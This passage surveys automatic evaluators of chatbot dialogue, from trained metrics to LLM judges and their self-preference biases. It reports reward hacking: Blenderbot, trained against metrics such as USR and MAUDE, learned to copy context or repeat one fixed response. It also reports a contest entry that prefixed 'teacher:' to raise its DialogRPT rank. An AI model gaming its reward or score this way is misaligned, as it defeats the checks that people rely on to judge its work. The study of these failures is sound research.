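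In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant mistakes that a capable chatbot might make. Each test item has two conversations about the same document, and in one the chatbot makes a single mistake in a single turn. It might contradict something it said earlier, forget an instruction, or invent an answer that the document doesn't contain. The flawed turn has to match the others in tone and length.

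A language model writes the flawed conversation and the better one separately, because an evaluator could otherwise find the mistake by looking for the only difference between them. It also gives the chatbot the same kind of difficulty in both. If the chatbot in one conversation invents an answer to an unanswerable question, the chatbot in the other also faces such a question but admits that it doesn't know. To get credit, an evaluator must identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of mistake.

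As the mistakes become subtler, it is less certain that the "bad" conversation is worse in the intended way. Automatic checks removed about a third of the 1,200 generated pairs. Tang and colleagues then read 120 of the remaining pairs and found problems with the labels of 17. The problems were concentrated among the pairs that were hardest for evaluators, which also best separate strong evaluators from each other.

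The ranking of evaluators also depends on which model writes the conversations. Among 21 language models tested as evaluators, GPT-5.5 came second on conversations it had written itself and seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third on its own conversations, while the order of the other 19 models hardly changed.

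## Responses optimised to score well

An evaluator can rank ordinary responses well and still fail when developers use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose among many candidate responses. Both uses favour the highest-scoring responses, including bad ones that the evaluator overrates. These overrated responses may be too rare in ordinary conversation to have appeared in the data researchers used to measure how well the evaluator agrees with people.

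### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Suppose that one in 10,000 of a chatbot's responses is of a bad kind to which an evaluator wrongly gives its highest score. A test with 300 rated responses has only a 3% chance of containing one, and a single one would barely change the correlation. Now suppose a program draws several candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It will keep a bad one whenever there is one among the candidates:

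| Candidates | Chance of keeping a bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes a response, the evaluator's score serves as the reward, and training makes the response more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. Each update to the chatbot's parameters is proportional to

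A × ∇ log p(r|c).

Here p(r|c) is the probability that the chatbot gives response r in context c, and ∇ log p(r|c) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. The advantage A is roughly the reward minus the expected reward. If the expected reward after John's movie proposal is 0.70, a score of 0.72 for "Great, which one?" gives an advantage of 0.02. A score of 0.98 for a copy of John's sentence gives an advantage of 0.28, 14 times as large. After the update the chatbot copies more often, so copying is rewarded more often and becomes even more probable.

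### Training a chatbot against six evaluators

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used this process to search for weaknesses in evaluators. They trained Facebook's chatbot Blenderbot using one evaluator's score at a time as the reward. Three of the six scores came from USR: its context classifier, its masked language model and the combination of the two. The other three came from MAUDE, from the human-or-machine classifier that Gao and colleagues had trained in rounds, and from Blenderbot's own language model, which scored a response by its likelihood.

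The conversations came from DailyDialog, EmpatheticDialogues and PersonaChat, giving 18 pairs of evaluator and dataset. For each pair, the team ran the training ten times, with 7,500 updates per run, and examined the run with the highest reward. The results therefore show how badly an evaluator can fail, which may be worse than in a typical run.

Some of these evaluators agreed well with people on ordinary responses. For each dataset, crowdworkers rated 600 to 800 responses written by several chatbots and by people. The Spearman correlations between these ratings and the scores from USR's context classifier were 0.52 to 0.61, and the combined USR score did about as well. Correlations were lower for the other evaluators, ranging from 0.09 to 0.36 for MAUDE, 0.20 to 0.29 for Blender likelihood, and −0.10 to 0.39 for the human-or-machine classifier.

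Training led Blenderbot to one of three habits:

- **Copying the context.** In one DailyDialog conversation, a patient felt fine until an hour ago and then doubled over, and the doctor asks about recent exercise. After training with USR's context classifier, the chatbot repeated both turns almost word for word. The classifier scored this 0.9986.
- **One fixed response.** With MAUDE as the reward on DailyDialog, 99% of the chatbot's responses were "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" MAUDE scored it 0.9901 even when the conversation was about a reply from Mr Zhang's superior.
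- **A template filled with words from the context.** With the combined USR score on EmpatheticDialogues, the chatbot denied something from the conversation, added "I'm sorry to hear that" and asked what the user meant. It did this to someone whose presentation had gone well, and scored 9.07. Human responses averaged 7.61.

Deriu and colleagues found a fixed response in 13 of the 18 cases, copying in three and a template in two. However, they apply the label "fixed" loosely. When the reward was Blender likelihood on PersonaChat, the most common response made up only 1% of the chatbot's output.

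A fixed response can suit some conversations. On PersonaChat, training with MAUDE produced questions about work and free time, which are normal between strangers. An evaluator that scores one response at a time can't detect that a chatbot says the same thing to everyone. The question about the car is a clearer failure, because MAUDE received the context and should have penalised the response for not fitting it. MAUDE's bias towards questions was already visible in its original test, where it gave higher scores to chatbots that people found inquisitive.

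### Higher scores than people

These are the average scores on DailyDialog. For the "copied context" column, Deriu and colleagues used the context as the response, without any training.

| Evaluator | Blenderbot before training | Human responses | Copied context | Learned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, context classifier | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 (copying) |
| USR, masked language model | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 (fixed) |
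| USR, combined | 4.951 | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.091 (template) |
| MAUDE | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 (fixed) |
| Human-or-machine classifier | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed) |
| Blender likelihood | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 (fixed) |

Across all three datasets, the learned responses had higher average scores than the human ones in 15 of the 18 cases, and plain copying did in 12. Even USR's context classifier, which was among the evaluators that agreed best with human ratings, gave copies almost the highest possible score. This is to be expected, because the classifier measures how strongly a response is associated with its context. Copying also makes the task of USR's masked language model easier, because the model can find each hidden word in the context.

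The combined USR score can also be fooled, since plain copying scored far higher than human responses. Training missed this strategy and instead learned a template that scored lower than human responses on both DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues. Deriu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training stops exploring too early. In one run, the chatbot's loss, which is low when it is nearly certain of every word, fell from about 4 to 0.5, while the share of its most common response rose from zero to 94%. A chatbot that nearly always writes the same sentence is unlikely to discover a better-scoring one. When such training fails to fool an evaluator, that is therefore only weak evidence that the evaluator is robust.

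The human-or-machine classifier gave copies lower scores than human responses on all three datasets, consistent with its earlier results on copied turns. However, a fixed string made up mostly of exclamation marks, asterisks and mild swearing scored over 700 times as high as the average human response on DailyDialog. The ratio is so large partly because the human average was only 0.0006. The classifier was trained on Reddit, and it classified nearly everything people wrote in DailyDialog as machine-written. Gao and colleagues had searched for such loopholes using copies of one chatbot, and a different chatbot exposed another.

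The case against Blender likelihood is weaker than the table suggests. It overrated the fixed response by scoring it above human responses, but it scored one of the study's ordinary chatbots well above both, at an average of 0.371. Raters gave that chatbot's responses 1.66 out of 2, slightly less than the 1.78 they gave human responses.

On DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues, five of the six average scores for human responses are identical to those of a chatbot that picks its replies from a list. The chatbot may have picked the real response nearly every time, or the table may contain a mistake. On PersonaChat, which has no such match, the learned responses also scored higher than the human ones under five of the six evaluators. Deriu and colleagues collected no human ratings of the learned responses, but most of their examples are obviously poor.

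### A contest scored with DialogRPT

Teams in a contest also have a reason to seek high scores. *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which eight teams built systems to write a teacher's next message in an online English lesson. The test set had 273 fragments of real lessons, each at most 100 tokens long. The organisers ranked ten entries by BERTScore, which compares a message with the one the teacher wrote, and by DialogRPT, the evaluator trained on Reddit votes and replies. They chose these two because both were well known, easy to install and reproducible. Only the three entries with the best average rank across the two scores went on to human evaluation.

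A team from Cornell entered the same GPT-4 messages twice, once as they were and once with "teacher:" in front of each. These are the DialogRPT scores:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with "teacher:" | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Real or random | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Human or machine | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Final score | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Rank among the ten entries | 6 | 1 | – |

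The label lowered the messages' relevance score from DialogRPT's real-or-random classifier. But it raised the upvote score enough that the final score, which multiplies the two kinds of sub-score, rose by almost a third. BERTScore stayed the same to two decimal places. The labelled entry came third overall and so reached the human evaluation. If the Cornell team had entered only the unlabelled messages, at least four other entries would have finished ahead of them under the same rules.

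Another team, RETUYT-InCo, tried answering every student with "Hello". This got the best upvote score and the best BERTScore precision, which measures how well the words in a message match those in the teacher's. A one-word message has few words that could fail to match. But upvotes and precision were each only part of the two scores that decided the ranking, so "Hello" would not necessarily have won. Vasselli and colleagues later included speaker labels and fixed greetings in their tests of newer evaluators.

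The winning system, *NAISTeacher* (Vasselli et al., 2023), also used DialogRPT to pick its messages, with much better results. It had GPT-3.5 write several candidates for each lesson and submitted the one with the highest DialogRPT score. Before choosing, it removed any "teacher:" label and discarded candidates that contained profanity, spoke as the student or asked for pronunciation practice, which makes no sense in a text chat.

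The team also used DialogRPT to improve the prompts. One prompt included the highest-scoring message from an earlier round as a good example and the lowest-scoring one as a bad example. This raised the average DialogRPT score from 36.5 to 40.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the real teachers' messages scored 32.8. Despite the high scores, the team chose not to use this prompt when the teacher had also written the previous message, because the new messages often read as if the student had replied in between.

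For the human evaluation, nearly 300 people who worked in education compared pairs of messages. They judged which one a teacher was more likely to have written, which showed a better understanding of the student and which helped the student more. The organisers turned these choices into ranks from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

| | Like a teacher | Understanding | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAISTeacher | 2.16 | 2.07 | 1.87 |
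| Real teacher | 3.11 | 3.10 | 3.09 |

All three finalists ranked above the real teacher, and NAISTeacher came first on every question. This result is less impressive than it sounds because some raters objected to the teacher's typos and missing capital letters, which are common in live chat, and nobody measured whether students learned more. An earlier study by two of the organisers also found the opposite, using raters who didn't have to work in education.

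DialogRPT did no obvious harm to NAISTeacher, probably because the program chose among a few sensible candidates and had already removed some known faults. But the contest can't show that DialogRPT helped, since nobody compared its choices with randomly chosen candidates. It also can't show how well the automatic ranking worked for the seven entries that people never rated.

The NAISTeacher team found that DialogRPT often gave higher scores to messages that gave the student the answer. When a student was trying to build a sentence about coal and electricity in Australia, a message containing most of the finished sentence scored 68.2, while one with hints for correcting the student's own attempt scored 50.3. The team suspected that DialogRPT simply scored longer messages higher, but their test didn't support this. When they asked GPT-3.5 for three to five sentences, the average length of one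 type of message rose from 26 to 42 words, but its DialogRPT score fell from 36.3 to 34.8.

Tack and colleagues concluded that future contests needed measures designed for teaching. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) describes how the 2025 edition reversed the task and focused on judging tutors' messages by teaching criteria, using mathematics lessons and messages from models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. The organisers left out human-likeness because current models nearly always sound human. For the same reason, a sub-score like DialogRPT's human-or-machine one is of little use.

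### Attempts at a remedy

Deriu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was no known remedy. Combining several evaluators, so that a response has to do well on all of them, works only if the evaluators don't overrate the same responses. The combined USR score fails on copies because copying raises the scores of both its components. Adding the human-or-machine classifier might help, since it gives copies low scores, and USR might in turn reject a string of asterisks. Deriu and colleagues didn't test this combination.

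The Cornell team in the BEA contest did train a chatbot with a combined reward, half BERTScore and half DialogRPT's upvote score. They used Flan-T5, a language model from Google, and compared it with GPT-4, which they hadn't trained on these lessons:

| | BERTScore, validation | BERTScore, test | DialogRPT, validation | DialogRPT, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 with combined reward | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
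| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Overfitting seems to explain Flan-T5's results on the validation data better than the team's view that the model had learned to exploit the two scores. A trick such as a fixed response should also have raised the DialogRPT score on the test data, and it didn't. Overfitting is also more plausible because some lesson fragments overlapped, so the correct message for one could appear in the context of another.

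There is better evidence for combined rewards from speech, although the rewards there were neither likelihoods nor classifiers of the kind USR uses. Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026), in *STEERDUPLEX*, trained a spoken chatbot that can listen and talk at the same time. In a side experiment, they trained it with one reward at a time and then with a combination, and counted how many of 96 replies were empty:

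| Reward | Empty replies |
|---|---|
| Replying promptly | 25 |
| Text alone | 47 |
| Spoken delivery, judged against written criteria | 41 |
| Audio quality | 41 |
| Combined | 4 |

The combination removed most of the empty replies, but not all. Tyagi and colleagues also had to close one loophole by hand. They rewarded their chatbot for stopping when a user interrupted, so a chatbot that never spoke could earn the reward. They changed the rule to give the reward only if the chatbot had been speaking before the interruption. A fix like this closes only the loophole it was written for, and someone has to notice that loophole first.

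Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes a chatbot less likely to abandon normal language for a single high-scoring string. Deriu and colleagues used the evaluator's score as the only reward, which is one reason their results were so extreme. Tyagi and colleagues used both a penalty of this kind and a combined reward in their main training, but some behaviour still got worse when training continued longer. The reward for handling interruptions rose from 0.45 to 0.79, but the time the chatbot kept talking after a listener's brief "uh-huh" fell from 3.2 to 2.0 seconds, although it was supposed to continue.

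The method of combining the rewards may have contributed. For each context, the chatbot produced a group of replies. For each component of the reward, the method subtracted the group's average and divided by its standard deviation, then added up the weighted results. This stops a component with large numbers from dominating. But if every reply in a group gets the same score on one component, that component adds nothing to the update and can't counteract the others.

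Developers can at least watch for these changes and stop training in time. Tyagi and colleagues chose which version of their chatbot to keep by testing it on separate development data. For text, Deriu and colleagues used simple measures that need no human ratings, such as the share of the most common response and the word overlap between response and context. They counted a response as fixed if it made up more than 70% of the output, and they counted the chatbot as copying if the average BLEU score between response and context was above 0.2. Together, the measures identified the chatbot's habit in 13 of the 18 cases but were inconclusive in the other five, where the chatbot varied its wording or didn't settle on a single response.

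## Large language models as evaluators

Developers now often have a large language model judge a chatbot's responses, using a prompt that describes a good response. Most of these evaluators still rely on token probabilities or classification. They differ from earlier evaluators mainly in which tokens' probabilities they use and where their training labels come from.

### Four ways to get a score

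GPTScore, from 2023, is the closest to the older likelihood scores. It is Pang and colleagues' coherence score with an instruction added before the conversation, such as a request for an interesting reply. Changing the instruction changes which quality is scored, but the score still depends on the response's general predictability. For example, if the request for an interesting reply raises an unusual answer's average log-probability from −4.0 to −3.5 and leaves "I don't know" at −1.2, "I don't know" still scores far higher.

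G-Eval, also from 2023, asks the model for a rating instead. The model works through a series of evaluation steps and then fills in a form with a number. G-Eval's score is not that number but the probability-weighted average of the five ratings, which Vasselli and colleagues also used. Here are invented probabilities for two replies to John's movie proposal:

| Rating | "Great, which one?" | "Okay." |
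|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Weighted score** | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The most probable rating is 4 for both replies, so only the weighted score separates them. The formula no longer includes the probability of the reply itself. G-Eval is in effect a classifier with five categories, much like UniEval with its two, "Yes" and "No". UniEval was trained for its categories on manufactured examples, while G-Eval relies on a general-purpose model's existing training.

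In the simplest design, the model writes a rating, or a choice between two responses, as text. This works even when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities. The model can also write an explanation of its verdict, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists as an advantage. But many responses get the same whole-number rating, and these ties accounted for many of the failures on deliberately bad responses.

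A reward model is a classifier trained on people's direct judgements of responses. Developers usually take a large language model, have it output a single number h, and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The usual loss is the one DialogRPT uses. Training on direct judgements instead of Reddit's votes and replies avoids confusing popularity with quality, but scores for responses to different prompts may still not be comparable. Labels are also expensive. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, put the usual requirement at thousands of labels, and ArmoRM, the reward model that clearly beat follow-up scoring with Llama 3, learned from about a million pairs.

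### Does likelihood still affect the ratings?

A model that writes a rating may still give higher ratings to text to which it assigns a higher likelihood. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* used G-Eval's weighted ratings and found this bias in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 by correlating the likelihood of texts with how much the models overrated them. To reduce the bias, the paper replaces the prompt's usual eight randomly chosen, human-scored examples with those on which the bias was worst: likely texts that the model had overrated and unlikely ones that it had underrated.

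| Task | Model | Bias, random examples | Bias, chosen examples | Agreement with people, random | Agreement with people, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing data | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Describing data | Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Correcting grammar | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Correcting grammar | Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

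The remedy nearly eliminated the bias in one of the four cases but left most of it in the other three. Agreement with human ratings rose in all four, so the chosen examples may have helped partly by showing GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 how people use the scale. The figures for GPT-3.5 are approximate because the researchers used Llama 2's likelihoods in place of GPT-3.5's, which OpenAI didn't provide.

When describing data, GPT-3.5 had a bias of 0.43 for relevance and 0.26 for fluency. This suggests a real error, because familiar phrasing may well make a description more fluent but doesn't make it more relevant to the data.

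*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) uses 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same message. The researchers computed the perplexity of each answer given the message, grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, and compared how often people and language models chose the first answer. The choices of four of the six models tracked perplexity more closely than people's choices did. A later check found the same for several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

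Wataoka and colleagues suggest that models overrate their own answers, a tendency called self-preference, because they favor text with low perplexity. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text. When the researchers compared answers with similar perplexity differences, most of the models chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

Two of their results make the explanation less certain. GPT-4 had the largest self-preference, but they couldn't include it in the perplexity analysis because OpenAI doesn't release the necessary probabilities. The open model oasst-pythia-12b favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, but slightly underrated its own.

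Newer studies also find that perplexity explains only part of such preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), M-Prometheus-14B chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, which could be in different languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variance in preference. With the perplexity difference held constant, the model still favoured an English answer more when the competing answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

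*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models favour answers from models in their own family. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared one another's answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. A win counted as 1, and a tie or a verdict that changed with the order counted as 0.5. Answers scored 0.067 higher on average when the evaluator came from the same family. These answers were also more predictable to the evaluators, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for answers from other families.

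After controls for quality, length and other features, belonging to the same family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. Controlling for likelihood as well reduced this to about 12%. In log-odds, the effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that likelihood causes 61% of the effect, since some other property could make an answer both more predictable and better rated. They measured likelihood on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

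### When the preference is a mistake

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. An early study, MT-Bench (2023), compared win rates and found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Wataoka and colleagues instead measure how often the model agrees with people's choices. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people had preferred its answer and 42.5% when they had preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of self-preference.

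Noise in the votes can inflate this measure. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and voters pick the worse answer 8% of the time. Voters then choose GPT-4's answer 878 times and the other one 122 times, about the same split as in the real data. An evaluator that always picked the better answer would agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 38% of the votes against it. Its measured self-preference would be 0.62, higher than GPT-4's.

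*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate quality from favouritism by subtracting trusted reference judgements from the scores that a model gives its own answers. Awuni and colleagues show how much such corrections can matter. When they compared an evaluator's scores for its own model family with its scores for other families, Qwen seemed heavily biased, at 0.160, and Yi unbiased, at −0.004. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest. When they instead compared different evaluators' scores for the same family's answers, the bias was 0.076 for both Qwen and Yi.

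They also checked their result against human labels for 248 comparisons, and accounting for these labels didn't reduce the family effect. This is moderately good evidence that the effect isn't just due to quality. The evidence would be stronger if the labels were more reliable, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid this difficulty. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program can verify, such as containing no commas or passing a code test. Using only requirements that an output had failed, they compared how often each model wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On code, the ratio of the first rate to the second was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and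 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.8 for the largest Qwen 3 model. On the simpler instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

These verdicts are wrong, but a preference for familiar text may not be the cause. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it again when checking the program. GPT-5's verdicts on code were right 97% of the time, so its ratio of 20 is probably also a ratio of two fairly small error rates.

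*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests a related explanation. It replaces the evaluating model's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checks whether the evaluator still chooses it. If it does, the choice reflects uncertainty about which answer is right rather than a preference for the evaluator's own writing. In reproductions of four well-known studies, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant, though some bias remained. The direct test for dialogue would change how predictable a response is without changing its quality. Awuni and colleagues recommend such an experiment but didn't run one.

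### Comparisons with older evaluators on dialogue

Prompted models don't always agree with people more closely than older evaluators do. In tests by Vasselli and colleagues, GPT-4 did much better than UniEval on DailyDialog, but UniEval did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on Topical-Chat. PMIScore also did much better than a prompted evaluator on relevance.

AutoMetrics combines existing evaluators with new ones written by a language model. From a description of the task and some human ratings, the model writes 17 prompted evaluators, each with its own criteria. A search program adds suitable ones from a bank of 48 existing evaluators, which includes GPT-2 perplexity, UniEval and several reward models. AutoMetrics runs 30 candidates on the rated examples, puts their scores on a common scale and weights each in proportion to its correlation with the ratings. It keeps the five with the largest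 weights and fits them again. The method works with few ratings, and results levelled off at about 80 ratings. But it doesn't correct for overlap, so if two of the five evaluators mostly measure length, length counts twice.

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five tasks. The dialogue task was to predict how helpful people had found chatbot responses in a collection called HelpSteer2. These are the Kendall correlations:

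| Evaluator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Best existing evaluator | 0.327 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on ratings | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.259 |
| AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.334 |
| AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B | 0.342 |

The best existing evaluator clearly beat the prompted GPT-4o-mini and nearly matched Qwen3-32B. It was probably a reward model, and it may have had an advantage because HelpSteer2 was published as training data for reward models. The result is not evidence about UniEval's dialogue version, because AutoMetrics classes it as needing a reference, which HelpSteer2 doesn't provide.

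AutoMetrics improved only slightly here on a prompted Qwen3-32B. Its largest gain, 33.4%, was on product descriptions. On HelpSteer2's development data, the single best candidate scored slightly higher than the combination of five (0.393 versus 0.387).

The result for ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, is a reason to be cautious about small evaluators fine-tuned on ratings. ModernBERT did poorly on most of the other tasks too. In DSTC12, the entry that drew partly on small models trained on human ratings also failed to beat a simple prompt. These small models may only have needed more ratings, so neither result shows that small models can't judge dialogue.

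Likelihood has also returned in a new form. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods*, compare a larger and a smaller model of the same type, on the assumption that the larger one is better. For each token they compute

m = log p(token | larger model) − log p(token | smaller model),

and then combine these values over the text. If both models find "I don't know" about equally probable, it scores close to zero, however common it is. A specific reply scores well if only the larger model can see why it fits. This removes some of the reward for bland wording, much as subtracting log p(r) does in PMI.

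Lu and colleagues also use the difference to make negative examples for a classifier. They lower the probability of tokens that the larger model favours, have the weakened model rewrite part of a real text, and train the classifier to tell the rewritten text from the original. They report closer agreement with human ratings than G-Eval achieves, including on dialogue coherence.

### Where older evaluators are still in use

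Cost is one reason to keep the older evaluators. Ryan and colleagues measured the memory and time that each evaluator in their bank needs:

| Evaluator | GPU memory | Time, compared with GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters | 129.6 GB | 22 times |
| LDL, a reward model with 27 billion parameters | 104.2 GB | 40 times |
| GRM, a reward model with 3 billion parameters | 6.0 GB | 1.3 times |
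| UniEval, dialogue version | 3.1 GB | 5.5 times |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | 3.0 GB | 1 |

UniEval and GPT-2 fit on an ordinary graphics card, while the two largest reward models don't. But GRM needs only twice as much memory as UniEval and was faster, so low computing requirements alone are a weak reason to use the older designs.

Repeatability is one reason to use an older evaluator. An old model with fixed parameters can give the same response the same score years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw the model behind a prompted evaluator. Ryan and colleagues found that evaluators they had generated with one language model worked less well with another, and they advise developers to generate new ones after switching models. When an evaluator compares two responses, their order can also affect the verdict, which can't happen when it scores one response at a time. Awuni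 and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, and Gemma's changed 78.8% of the time.

The older evaluators are less suited to long, varied conversations. Joko (2026), in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, notes that USR, UniEval and many later evaluators mainly judge single turns with a fixed history. Joko's evaluator, FACE, evaluates whole conversations. It splits a chatbot's responses into small pieces, has a large language model rate each piece, and combines the ratings into a score for each quality being evaluated.

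Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose likelihood for *MPCEval*, a new set of measures for group conversations, because they consider prompted evaluators hard to reproduce and too sensitive to wording. Their score is 1 divided by the perplexity. On discussions of a logic puzzle, human turns averaged 0.232, and six language-model systems averaged between 0.757 and 0.918. Zhang and colleagues describe the human turns as less predictable rather than worse, and report the score alongside measures of novelty, topic and fit with the speaker. Treating the score as a measure of quality would rank people far below all six systems.

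One of their examples suggests that a prompted evaluator such as G-Eval can share this preference. In a discussion of which cards to turn over, someone proposed all the odd and even numbers, and another person asked, "hm why the odd numbers". In place of that question, a language model wrote a complete explanation of the solution. BARTScore, a likelihood-based evaluator, scored the explanation −3.1 and the question −6.0. For engagement, G-Eval scored the explanation 2.7 and UniEval scored it 2.0, while both gave the question 1.0. Nobody collected human ratings of the two turns, but the question was a natural response to the proposal.
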